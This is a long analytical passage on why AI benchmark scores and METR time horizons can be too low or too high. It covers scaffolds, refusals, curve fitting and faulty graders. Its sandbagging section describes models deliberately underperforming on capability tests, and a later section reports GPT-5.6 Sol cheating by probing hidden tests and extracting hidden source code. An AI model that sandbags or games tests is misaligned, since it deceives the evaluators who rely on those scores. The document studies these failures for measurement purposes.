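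Researchers also disagree about whether the model or the scaffold affects scores more. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

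The two analyses measured different things. Shi and colleagues included very small models alongside leading ones, which widens the range of model effects, and they tried only two established scaffolds per model. Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, which removes some of the difference between models because stronger models tend to cost more. Many of their scaffolds were also specialised for a single benchmark. Neither ratio would necessarily hold for another set of models and scaffolds.

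Trying several scaffolds can uncover abilities that a single scaffold would miss. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 software tasks. Only 52 tasks were solved by all five, and the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one other solved. But some of those 37 may be luck. Liu and Han found that the tasks only one scaffold solved in a first run were not the ones it alone solved in the next. Running the best scaffold five times might also have solved some of the 37, so a fair test of the other four would compare the tasks they add with the tasks those reruns add.

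The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain. A scaffold that does too much of the work can hide differences between models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold that performed every critical step gave the highest average scores and left the models tied.

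### Further training

An evaluator can fine-tune a model before the test, which means training it further, for instance on worked examples of similar tasks. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of various "post-training enhancements", which include both fine-tuning and scaffolds. According to a summary by Gundlach and colleagues, some techniques improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in the computing power used for the original training. A scaffold called LATS was equivalent to about a tenfold increase.

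Those figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now do more of this work before release, especially through reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, so evaluators probably have less to gain on tasks with checkable answers. They may have more to gain on tasks that have no simple way to score the result, because models are harder to train on those.

There is little direct evidence on recent models. Liu and Han cite 2026 work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. The original models' scores varied far less between scaffolds. An evaluator who trains a model in one scaffold and tests it in another may therefore create a new elicitation gap while trying to close the old one. In its February note, METR considered a related case, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers specialised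 for Codex. METR doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but did not measure this.

Whether a test should include fine-tuning depends on who could fine-tune the model. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service or loses control of the weights.

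### Refusals

A model that has learned to decline harmful requests may also decline test questions, particularly in tests of dangerous skills. Suppose it refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the other 80. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 75% figure is right only if the model would have solved the refused tasks as often as the rest, and it is too high if the model mostly refused the hardest ones. The evaluator knows only that the model could have solved between 60% and 80% of the tasks.

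For ordinary use, 60% is the right figure, because a refusal doesn't help the user. As an estimate of what the model could do if its safeguards failed, 60% is only a minimum. Developers can avoid this underestimate by testing a version without the safeguards. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes a result from such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, though the test measured whether the model stays within its authorised scope.

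Starace's study shows how much the treatment of missing answers can change a result. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 348 did not finish, mostly because of a software defect and in a few cases because of content filters. The main analysis counted failed attempts as wrong, which lowered the scores of the two scaffolds with a planning step, since the defect mainly affected them. In that analysis, the gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points on the harder questions. It reached 28 only when Starace left out the attempts with the defect.

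### Tests of outdated models

A score can be accurate for the model tested and still be too low as an estimate of what current AI can do. Readers who take "AI" in a paper's title to mean the best systems available will then underestimate AI capabilities, as they would with an elicitation gap, although strictly that term concerns a single model.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first published in May and revised in September, measured how common this is in academic research. It identified 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education, out of 112,303 papers dated January 2022 to April 2026. A language model did most of the sorting and data extraction, and people checked a sample.

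They measured distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = index of the best model available at the time of testing − index of the best model tested

The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by 4.07 points per year of publication. A constant delay produces a larger gap when the best models improve faster, so this growth doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have become slower.

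The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap from 10.45 to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that stated a date, the median was 3.52. These papers may be unusually careful, but the result suggests that 10.45 could be well above the typical gap. The direction of the gap is more certain, since the median stayed positive under every assumption they tried.

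In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, though most of these papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT" and the audit assigned it a 2023 version. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general rather than about particular models. Papers with negative conclusions did not test significantly older models than papers with positive ones, so outdated models don't seem to be the main reason for negative findings.

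The audit also found that most papers leave out much of the protocol. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Among full texts on models that can use tools, only 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied. A reader of the other papers can't tell whether there was an elicitation gap or how large it might be.

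Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such omissions could add up by lowering a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps, such as using an older model, turning off reasoning and using a poorer scaffold. They calculated the 9.9% rather than measuring it. They interpolated six of the steps, and the other three come from published results that also involve a change of model. They also multiplied the losses as if each were independent, although a good scaffold can partly make up for a weak prompt. They did not rerun any study with a newer model, so the audit can't show how many published conclusions would change.

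### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance to avoid restrictions that a high score would lead to. Low effort alone doesn't prove it. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult tasks, and did so more often in a general scaffold than in OpenAI's own. Giving up may reflect a trained preference for short answers rather than deliberate underperformance.

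This makes it unlike the other causes, because the size of the error can depend on what the test is for. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of tasks, but withholds half of its correct answers when it takes the test for a check on dangerous abilities. Its expected score is

80% × (1 − 0.5) = 40%

Repeating the test would not reveal the error. The same model would score 80% on an equally difficult test that seemed harmless. A faulty scaffold would usually lower both scores, so an evaluator could find the fault on harmless tasks and fix it before the test that matters. If the model is sandbagging, a good score on the harmless test is weak evidence that its score on the other test is accurate. Trying more prompts or scaffolds may not help either, because the model may hold back for the same reason under all of them.

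A model can adjust its performance to a test's purpose only if it has some idea what that purpose is. Models have sometimes stated in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In experiments, some have given wrong answers after reading that a high score would count against them. These cases show that sandbagging is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary evaluations.

Models also do not consistently recognise that they are being evaluated. In METR's February comparison, GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex with a report to a user who did not exist, for example offering to save its changes. METR took this as a sign that the model had not realised it was in a fully automated evaluation. This is evidence from one model in one scaffold, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

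Evaluators can't tell from scores alone whether a model held back. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also examined the model's reasoning and relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's training, its expected abilities and how well OpenAI had elicited them. Reasoning that mentions a plan to fail would be strong evidence of sandbagging, but finding no such plan is weaker evidence of honest effort. Outside evaluators also can't always read the reasoning. ARC Prize, for example, could not see the reasoning that its Provider Adapter preserved for Astra.

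## Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can fail to measure the limit of a model's ability even when the evaluator has avoided all these problems. Suppose a model has a good scaffold, plenty of tokens and no reason to hold back, and it solves nearly every task. The test has then reached its ceiling, and the evaluator learns that the model can do tasks this hard, but not how much harder the tasks could get before it failed.

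If the result is a percentage, a ceiling hides differences between strong models. METR's curve with β set to 1 gives a success rate of 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the model's time horizon. Under this formula, a model with a horizon of 160 hours solves 91% of 16-hour tasks and a model with a horizon of 1,600 hours solves 99%, so a tenfold difference in horizon changes the score by eight percentage points.

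Running out of hard tasks also affects time horizons, even though they have no maximum. A horizon longer than the longest tasks is extrapolated from the fitted curve, and it can be too high or too low.

### How the curve produces a horizon

METR's formula can also be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

The log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. With β = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds, so a model with an eight-hour horizon has even odds on an eight-hour task, 1 to 2 on a 16-hour task and 1 to 4 on a 32-hour task.

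METR fits h and β for each model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. As METR explains in its March note on modelling assumptions, each task contributes

S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)

to the total, where S is the share of attempts that succeeded and p is the curve's prediction. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.

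For a task the model always solves, only the first term counts, and for a given β that term increases with h. Only failures therefore keep the estimated horizon from rising. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the estimate depends on its failures on shorter tasks and on the assumption that the curve has the right shape.

### Five tasks at the top

Suppose the five longest tasks in a test each take a person 16 hours, and β is 1. If the results are independent, a model's chance of solving all five is (1/(1 + 16/h))⁵.

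| True horizon | Chance of solving one 16-hour task | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 3% |
| 40 hours | 71% | 19% |
| 160 hours | 91% | 62% |

Five successes are good evidence that the horizon is longer than 16 hours. At the usual 5% level, they rule out anything below about 19.5 hours, but they set no upper limit. They are more likely if the horizon is 160 hours than if it is 40, and more likely still if it is 1,600.

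Even the lower limit assumes that the five tasks are separate tests of the model. If they are so alike that a model able to do one can do them all, five successes count as one, and the limit drops from 19.5 hours to about 50 minutes.

Only failures on harder tasks can set an upper limit on the horizon. Suppose the evaluator adds five 160-hour tasks and the model fails them all. The chance of that is 62% if the horizon is 16 hours, 33% if it is 40 and 3% if it is 160. The combined result of five successes and five failures is most probable at a horizon of about 51 hours (the square root of 16 × 160), where its chance is 6.4%. At 16 hours and at 160 hours, its chance is 1.9%. The horizon is still very uncertain, but the data are now evidence against very high values too.

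### The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its newly expanded task suite as nearly saturated. That month's leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, but the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artifact.

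For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR notes that this is not how long a model can work independently. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers measurements in this range unstable. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts its cheating.

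In the Mythos Preview result, "at least 16 hours" marks the point above which METR doesn't trust its task suite to produce a figure. The true horizon could still be shorter than 16 hours. The estimate has a wide interval, which shows how far it could move with a different draw of tasks and attempts, and that interval extends well below 16 hours.

The interval and the bound come from the same curve and the same human task times. A mistake in the curve or the times would shift both, so neither shows whether the estimate is biased. More tasks of the same lengths would narrow the interval, and longer tasks could replace "at least 16 hours" with an actual figure, but a faulty curve could still make that figure too high or too low.

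*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the missing figure by extrapolating from Opus 4.6. It puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval. It also argues that the horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, because Anthropic reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. This is weak evidence, because with β = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve at least two of three 40-hour tasks about 20% of the time.

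Another approach converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a similar index, into a time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that questions whether such figures describe real work, reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. It also cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

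These estimates can use tests that still have hard questions left, but the conversion from scores to time horizons comes from models that METR could measure. Small errors in that conversion grow quickly. If the horizon doubles every five points, a model 15 points above the last reliable measurement has a horizon eight times longer. If it doubles every four points, the factor is about 13, and if it doubles every six, the factor is less than 6.

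### How the fitting raised recent estimates

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting that had made the 50% horizons of recent models too long. The correction lowered them by up to 20%. Until then, the program had maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians use penalties like this, known as regularisation, to keep sparse data from producing extreme estimates, but this one made every curve shallower than the data supported. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

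The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flattened curve that still matches the model's results on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than the horizon, and flattening the curve moves the 50% point to a shorter length.

A small example shows how much the slope matters. Suppose the data establish that a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then

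h = 2 × 4^(1/β)

This gives eight hours if β is 1, about 14.5 hours if β is 0.7 and 32 hours if β is 0.5. Tasks of 10 or 20 hours would show which slope is right, but a suite near its ceiling has few of them. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

Removing the penalty solved only part of the problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Under maximum likelihood, failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much loss as failing one predicted at 50%. The fit reduces that loss by making the curve shallower, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon.

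METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to running out of hard tasks in the suite.

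METR also tried other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. A logistic curve with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Reporting the 80% horizon keeps the figure in a range where the suite has more tasks, but that figure is no less sensitive to the choice of curve.

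### Errors in the human times

The curve also depends on METR's estimates of task length, which are noisy. METR investigated the effect of this noise with a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and projected the trend back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. METR gives the corrected values and the percentage changes, from which the uncorrected values can be calculated.

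| Curve | 50% horizon before noise correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, with at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic, with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The corrections overlap. Using one slope for all models lowers the estimate by 30%, and correcting the logistic curve for noise lowers it by 36%. Applying both percentages in turn would give 5.4 hours, but METR's calculation with both changes gives 7.9 hours. The noise correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%.

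The choice of tasks can matter as much as these corrections. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Most of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of problem.

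Other errors in the human times make horizons too short. METR's task lengths leave out people who tried and failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis with code mostly written by AI, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. This is about as large as the noise correction and in the opposite direction, so METR's human times do not clearly bias horizons upward overall.

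The growth trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

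Errors that affect only the strongest models do change the slope. METR's noise correction barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Lowering Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% moves it back by about 0.64 of a doubling, or two and a half months if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler also noted that if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the measured doubling time could be wrong. The available data could not test for this possible bias.

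### METR's longer tasks

METR extended its suite in an update on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The update also adds more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report evidence from tests of public models and conclude that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

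Timing people on very long tasks is slow and expensive, and METR already relied heavily on estimates before the update. When it released the 228-task suite, METR noted that only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times.

Some of these estimates are probably wrong by a factor of four or more. In the earlier example, the model solved five 16-hour tasks and failed five 160-hour ones, giving a horizon of about 51 hours. If the five harder tasks would take a person only 40 hours each, a quarter of the estimate, the horizon halves to about 25 hours. Independent errors in the five lengths would partly cancel out, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks would not.

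Longer tasks also test the assumption that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line, using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

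Difficulty may not keep rising along the straight line seen at the long end of the old suite once tasks take people weeks. If it rises more slowly there, a small improvement in a model would greatly increase its time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with plots that check how well human time predicts difficulty for models, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics in their update.

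## Errors that make scores too high

A model can pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure. It may cheat or remember the answer, or the evaluator may report only a lucky run. Even genuine successes can overstate the model's ability if the test tasks are much tidier than the work they stand for. Because of these errors, not every score is a minimum, even though small computing budgets, poor scaffolds, refusals and sandbagging all make scores too low.

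### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

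The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| Score for a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | — |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each rule assumes something different about how the model would have done if it had not cheated. Let H be the share of all runs that succeed honestly, C the share that cheat, and q the share of cheating runs that would have succeeded honestly. Then

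honest success rate = H + C × q

Scoring cheating runs as failures assumes that none of them would have succeeded without cheating, and scoring them as successes assumes that all of them would have. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest runs.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 cheating runs. Its success rate is 30% if cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. On METR's curve with β = 1, the corresponding time horizons are about 7, 16 and 37 hours.

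Counting every cheating run as a failure makes the score too low if the model cheated to save effort on tasks it could have done, and counting them all as successes makes it too high if the model cheated because it was stuck. Excluding the runs probably also makes the score too high, because a stuck model has more reason to look for an exploit, so this would remove hard tasks more often than easy ones. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

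The 11.3-hour figure could itself be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. The figure also depends partly on Sol's tendency to cheat, which METR thinks can vary with the prompt and the wording of the task. A later version that cheated less could get a longer horizon without being more skilled.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is close to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and below the one for Claude Mythos Preview. METR based its overall judgement on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It believed that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

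### Leaked answers and faulty graders

A model can also pass a test because it saw the answer in training. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair problems, and found that leading models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI also found errors that make scores too low. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

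Faulty tests lower scores, while memorized fixes raise them. Suppose a model can correctly fix 80% of the problems, but the faulty tests reject all its correct solutions to those 82. Its score falls to 67%. If it has also memorized the official fix for half of the 82, its score rises to 75%. That is five points below the true rate, and it is that close only because the eight points gained from memorization partly offset the 13 lost to faulty tests.

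If the faulty tests always rejected a model's own solutions, a model that had memorized none of the official fixes could score at most 84%. This limit is not strict, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty test by luck, but a rise from 80% to 85% might still come from memorizing more fixes rather than from better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

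The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the other 362. OpenAI looked at problems that models fail, which is where tests that reject correct solutions mainly turn up. Tests that accept wrong solutions would turn up mainly among problems that models pass, so the audit doesn't establish which kind of grading error is more common overall.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin raises the problem of leaked answers for METR's original time-horizon suite. Of its 170 tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST and belonged to 46 families of similar tasks. Witkin traced 35 of those families and found that 11 had public solutions. In another ten, the tasks were public but the solutions were not. He argues that memorised solutions would raise scores on some tasks and not others, which makes the results hard to interpret.

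The fact that a solution is public doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Removing the public tasks from METR's newer suite changed most models' time horizons only slightly, so leaked answers probably don't inflate most estimates by much, though the estimate for Opus 4.6 may be an exception.

### Picking the highest score

An evaluator can inflate a score without any fault in the tasks or the model's behaviour. Suppose the evaluator tests ten methods on 50 tasks each, and all ten have a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is

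√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7.1 percentage points

The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning method scores about 61%. The table shows the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of methods and tasks.

| Methods tried | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
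| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 |

The winner's score is inflated less when every method runs on the same tasks, because some tasks are easy or hard for all of them. If only a third of the 50 tasks are coin flips and the rest always have the same outcome, roughly the pattern METR saw with GPT-5, the relevant standard error falls to 4.1 points and the winner's average score is about 56%.

Trying more methods and reporting the highest score reduces the elicitation gap but increases the error from luck, unless the evaluator retests the best method on new tasks. This error can be small. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was the highest of six scores at different effort levels, but luck may account for only about a point of it, because the other five were almost as high.

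### Tasks tidier than real work

Even a score free of all these errors can overestimate performance on real work. Lee points out that benchmarks mostly use self-contained tasks with clear goals and answers that are easy to check. At work, tasks depend on one another and on other people, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

One of Witkin's main objections to the time horizon is that METR's tasks differ from real ones. METR listed five differences in its original paper: a program scores the results, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, single mistakes seldom matter, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it. METR also rated tasks for "messiness". No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making that the headline result.

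The models in that paper are from early 2025 or earlier, so the 30% figure is out of date. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on the messier half of the tasks, which supports Witkin's view that tidy tasks overstate performance on real ones. But the models improved at a similar rate on both halves. METR scored even its messier tasks automatically, so they may still be tidier than most real work.

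Witkin's more serious objection is to how METR measured human completion times. METR used 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, by people it had recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin says gave them a reason to work slowly. Slow human times would make METR's estimates of the models' time horizons too high.

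The bonuses discouraged people from working slowly to earn more hourly pay. Anyone who finished a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person got a further bonus of their full rate times that average. For someone on $75 an hour doing a task that averages four hours, an extra hour of work earned $75 but could cost them a $300 bonus. A small sample from one network makes the times less certain, but it gives no particular reason to think they are too long. If METR's contacts were more skilled than most programmers, the times would be too short.

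In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the chart covers only software and that 50% success is a poor guide to reliability. This is mainly a warning against using the horizon to answer a different question. A 16-hour horizon at 50% success on a set of software tasks can be accurate and still be little help to an employer deciding which jobs it can safely hand over to AI.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

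Records of AI use inside companies give a more direct measure of performance at work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimated success rates for research tasks that the company's coding agents did on their own. The horizons in the table below come from METR's curve, with β = 1 and the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths, and not from OpenAI.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Implied 50% horizon in March | Implied 50% horizon in October |
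|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 51 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 51 minutes | 3.0 hours |

The October horizons are far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. But the horizons grew by a factor of 2.9 or 3.6 in seven months, doubling every four to five months, which is close to the four-month doubling time of METR's benchmark. If these figures are right, benchmarks overstate how much agents can do at OpenAI but don't greatly overstate how fast they are improving.

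Some of the growth may come from a change in the tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of everything else. If the share of monitoring tasks rises from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate rises from 35% to 45% even though the agents haven't improved. If researchers instead gave agents harder work as they came to trust them, the figures would understate the improvement.

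The success rates could also be too high. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI was also less strict about human help in its earlier figures, from September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

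### Judgement and laboratory work

METR's November update, which added longer tasks, also tested judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models are improving at this work too, but these ratings can't measure how quickly. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

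Developers can train models more easily on tasks that a program can check, so scores on those tasks may rise faster than ability at other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised a similar concern in its study of Anthropic. Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, but METR noted that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement. The index may also understate the improvement if automating more research speeds up progress further.

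A randomised trial in biology provides evidence from outside software. Hong and colleagues, who published it in February 2026, tested whether language models helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Models already did well on written biology tests, but only four of the participants who could use them (5.2%) completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of those who had only the internet.

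The trial had too few successes to establish that the models made no difference. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rate runs from nine percentage points lower with models to six points higher, so the models could have almost doubled the rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has used 2026 models. The trial still shows that a high score on written questions can't replace measuring how much a model helps a beginner in the lab.

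### Naam's comparison

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Benchmark estimates, converted from Epoch's index to time horizons, are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

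Part of the gap comes from that conversion. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the factor of 33 comes from extrapolating to newer models. The extrapolation may be reasonable, since newer models are stronger, but it isn't a benchmark result.

Another part of the gap probably comes from how the two sources measure human time. The programmers METR timed were skilled but new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the project, adjusting for a full tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. Naam argues, however, that the gaps are too large for this difference to explain.

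The choice of 80% also makes the gap very sensitive to tasks that no agent could have completed. Let u be the share of such tasks, perhaps because the instructions were ambiguous or a tool was broken. With β = 1, the success rate on tasks of length t is

(1 − u) / (1 + t/h)

When u is zero, the 50% horizon is h and the 80% horizon is h/4. The 80% horizon falls to h/8 when u is 10% and to h/16 when u is 15%. When u is 20%, agents don't reach 80% success on tasks of any length. The 50% horizon falls much less, to 0.7h when u is 15%.

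Naam's figure of 16 minutes already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for tool errors, and he finds that the uncertainty barely affects his conclusions. But the formula shows that changing the adjustment by five percentage points can change the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

Naam also says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The 50% horizons in the earlier table grew quickly, but they cover March to October, so both results can be right. Changes in how researchers use agents could also hide progress at the 80% level. If researchers became more trusting and gave vaguer instructions, so that u rose from 10% to 15%, the 80% horizon would halve, which would cancel out a doubling of h.

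A factor of 33 in task length can also exaggerate the difference in usefulness. If β were 1, an agent with an 80% horizon of nine hours would complete about 93% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Measured by completion rate, the benchmark-based estimate is too high by a factor of about two.

### Poor elicitation at work

Agents may also fail at work because people use them badly. Infobae reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Someone supervising four agents may give each one brief instructions and little feedback. A benchmark task usually has complete instructions and working tools, so some of the difference between success rates on benchmarks and at work may be an elicitation gap at work rather than a fault in the benchmark.

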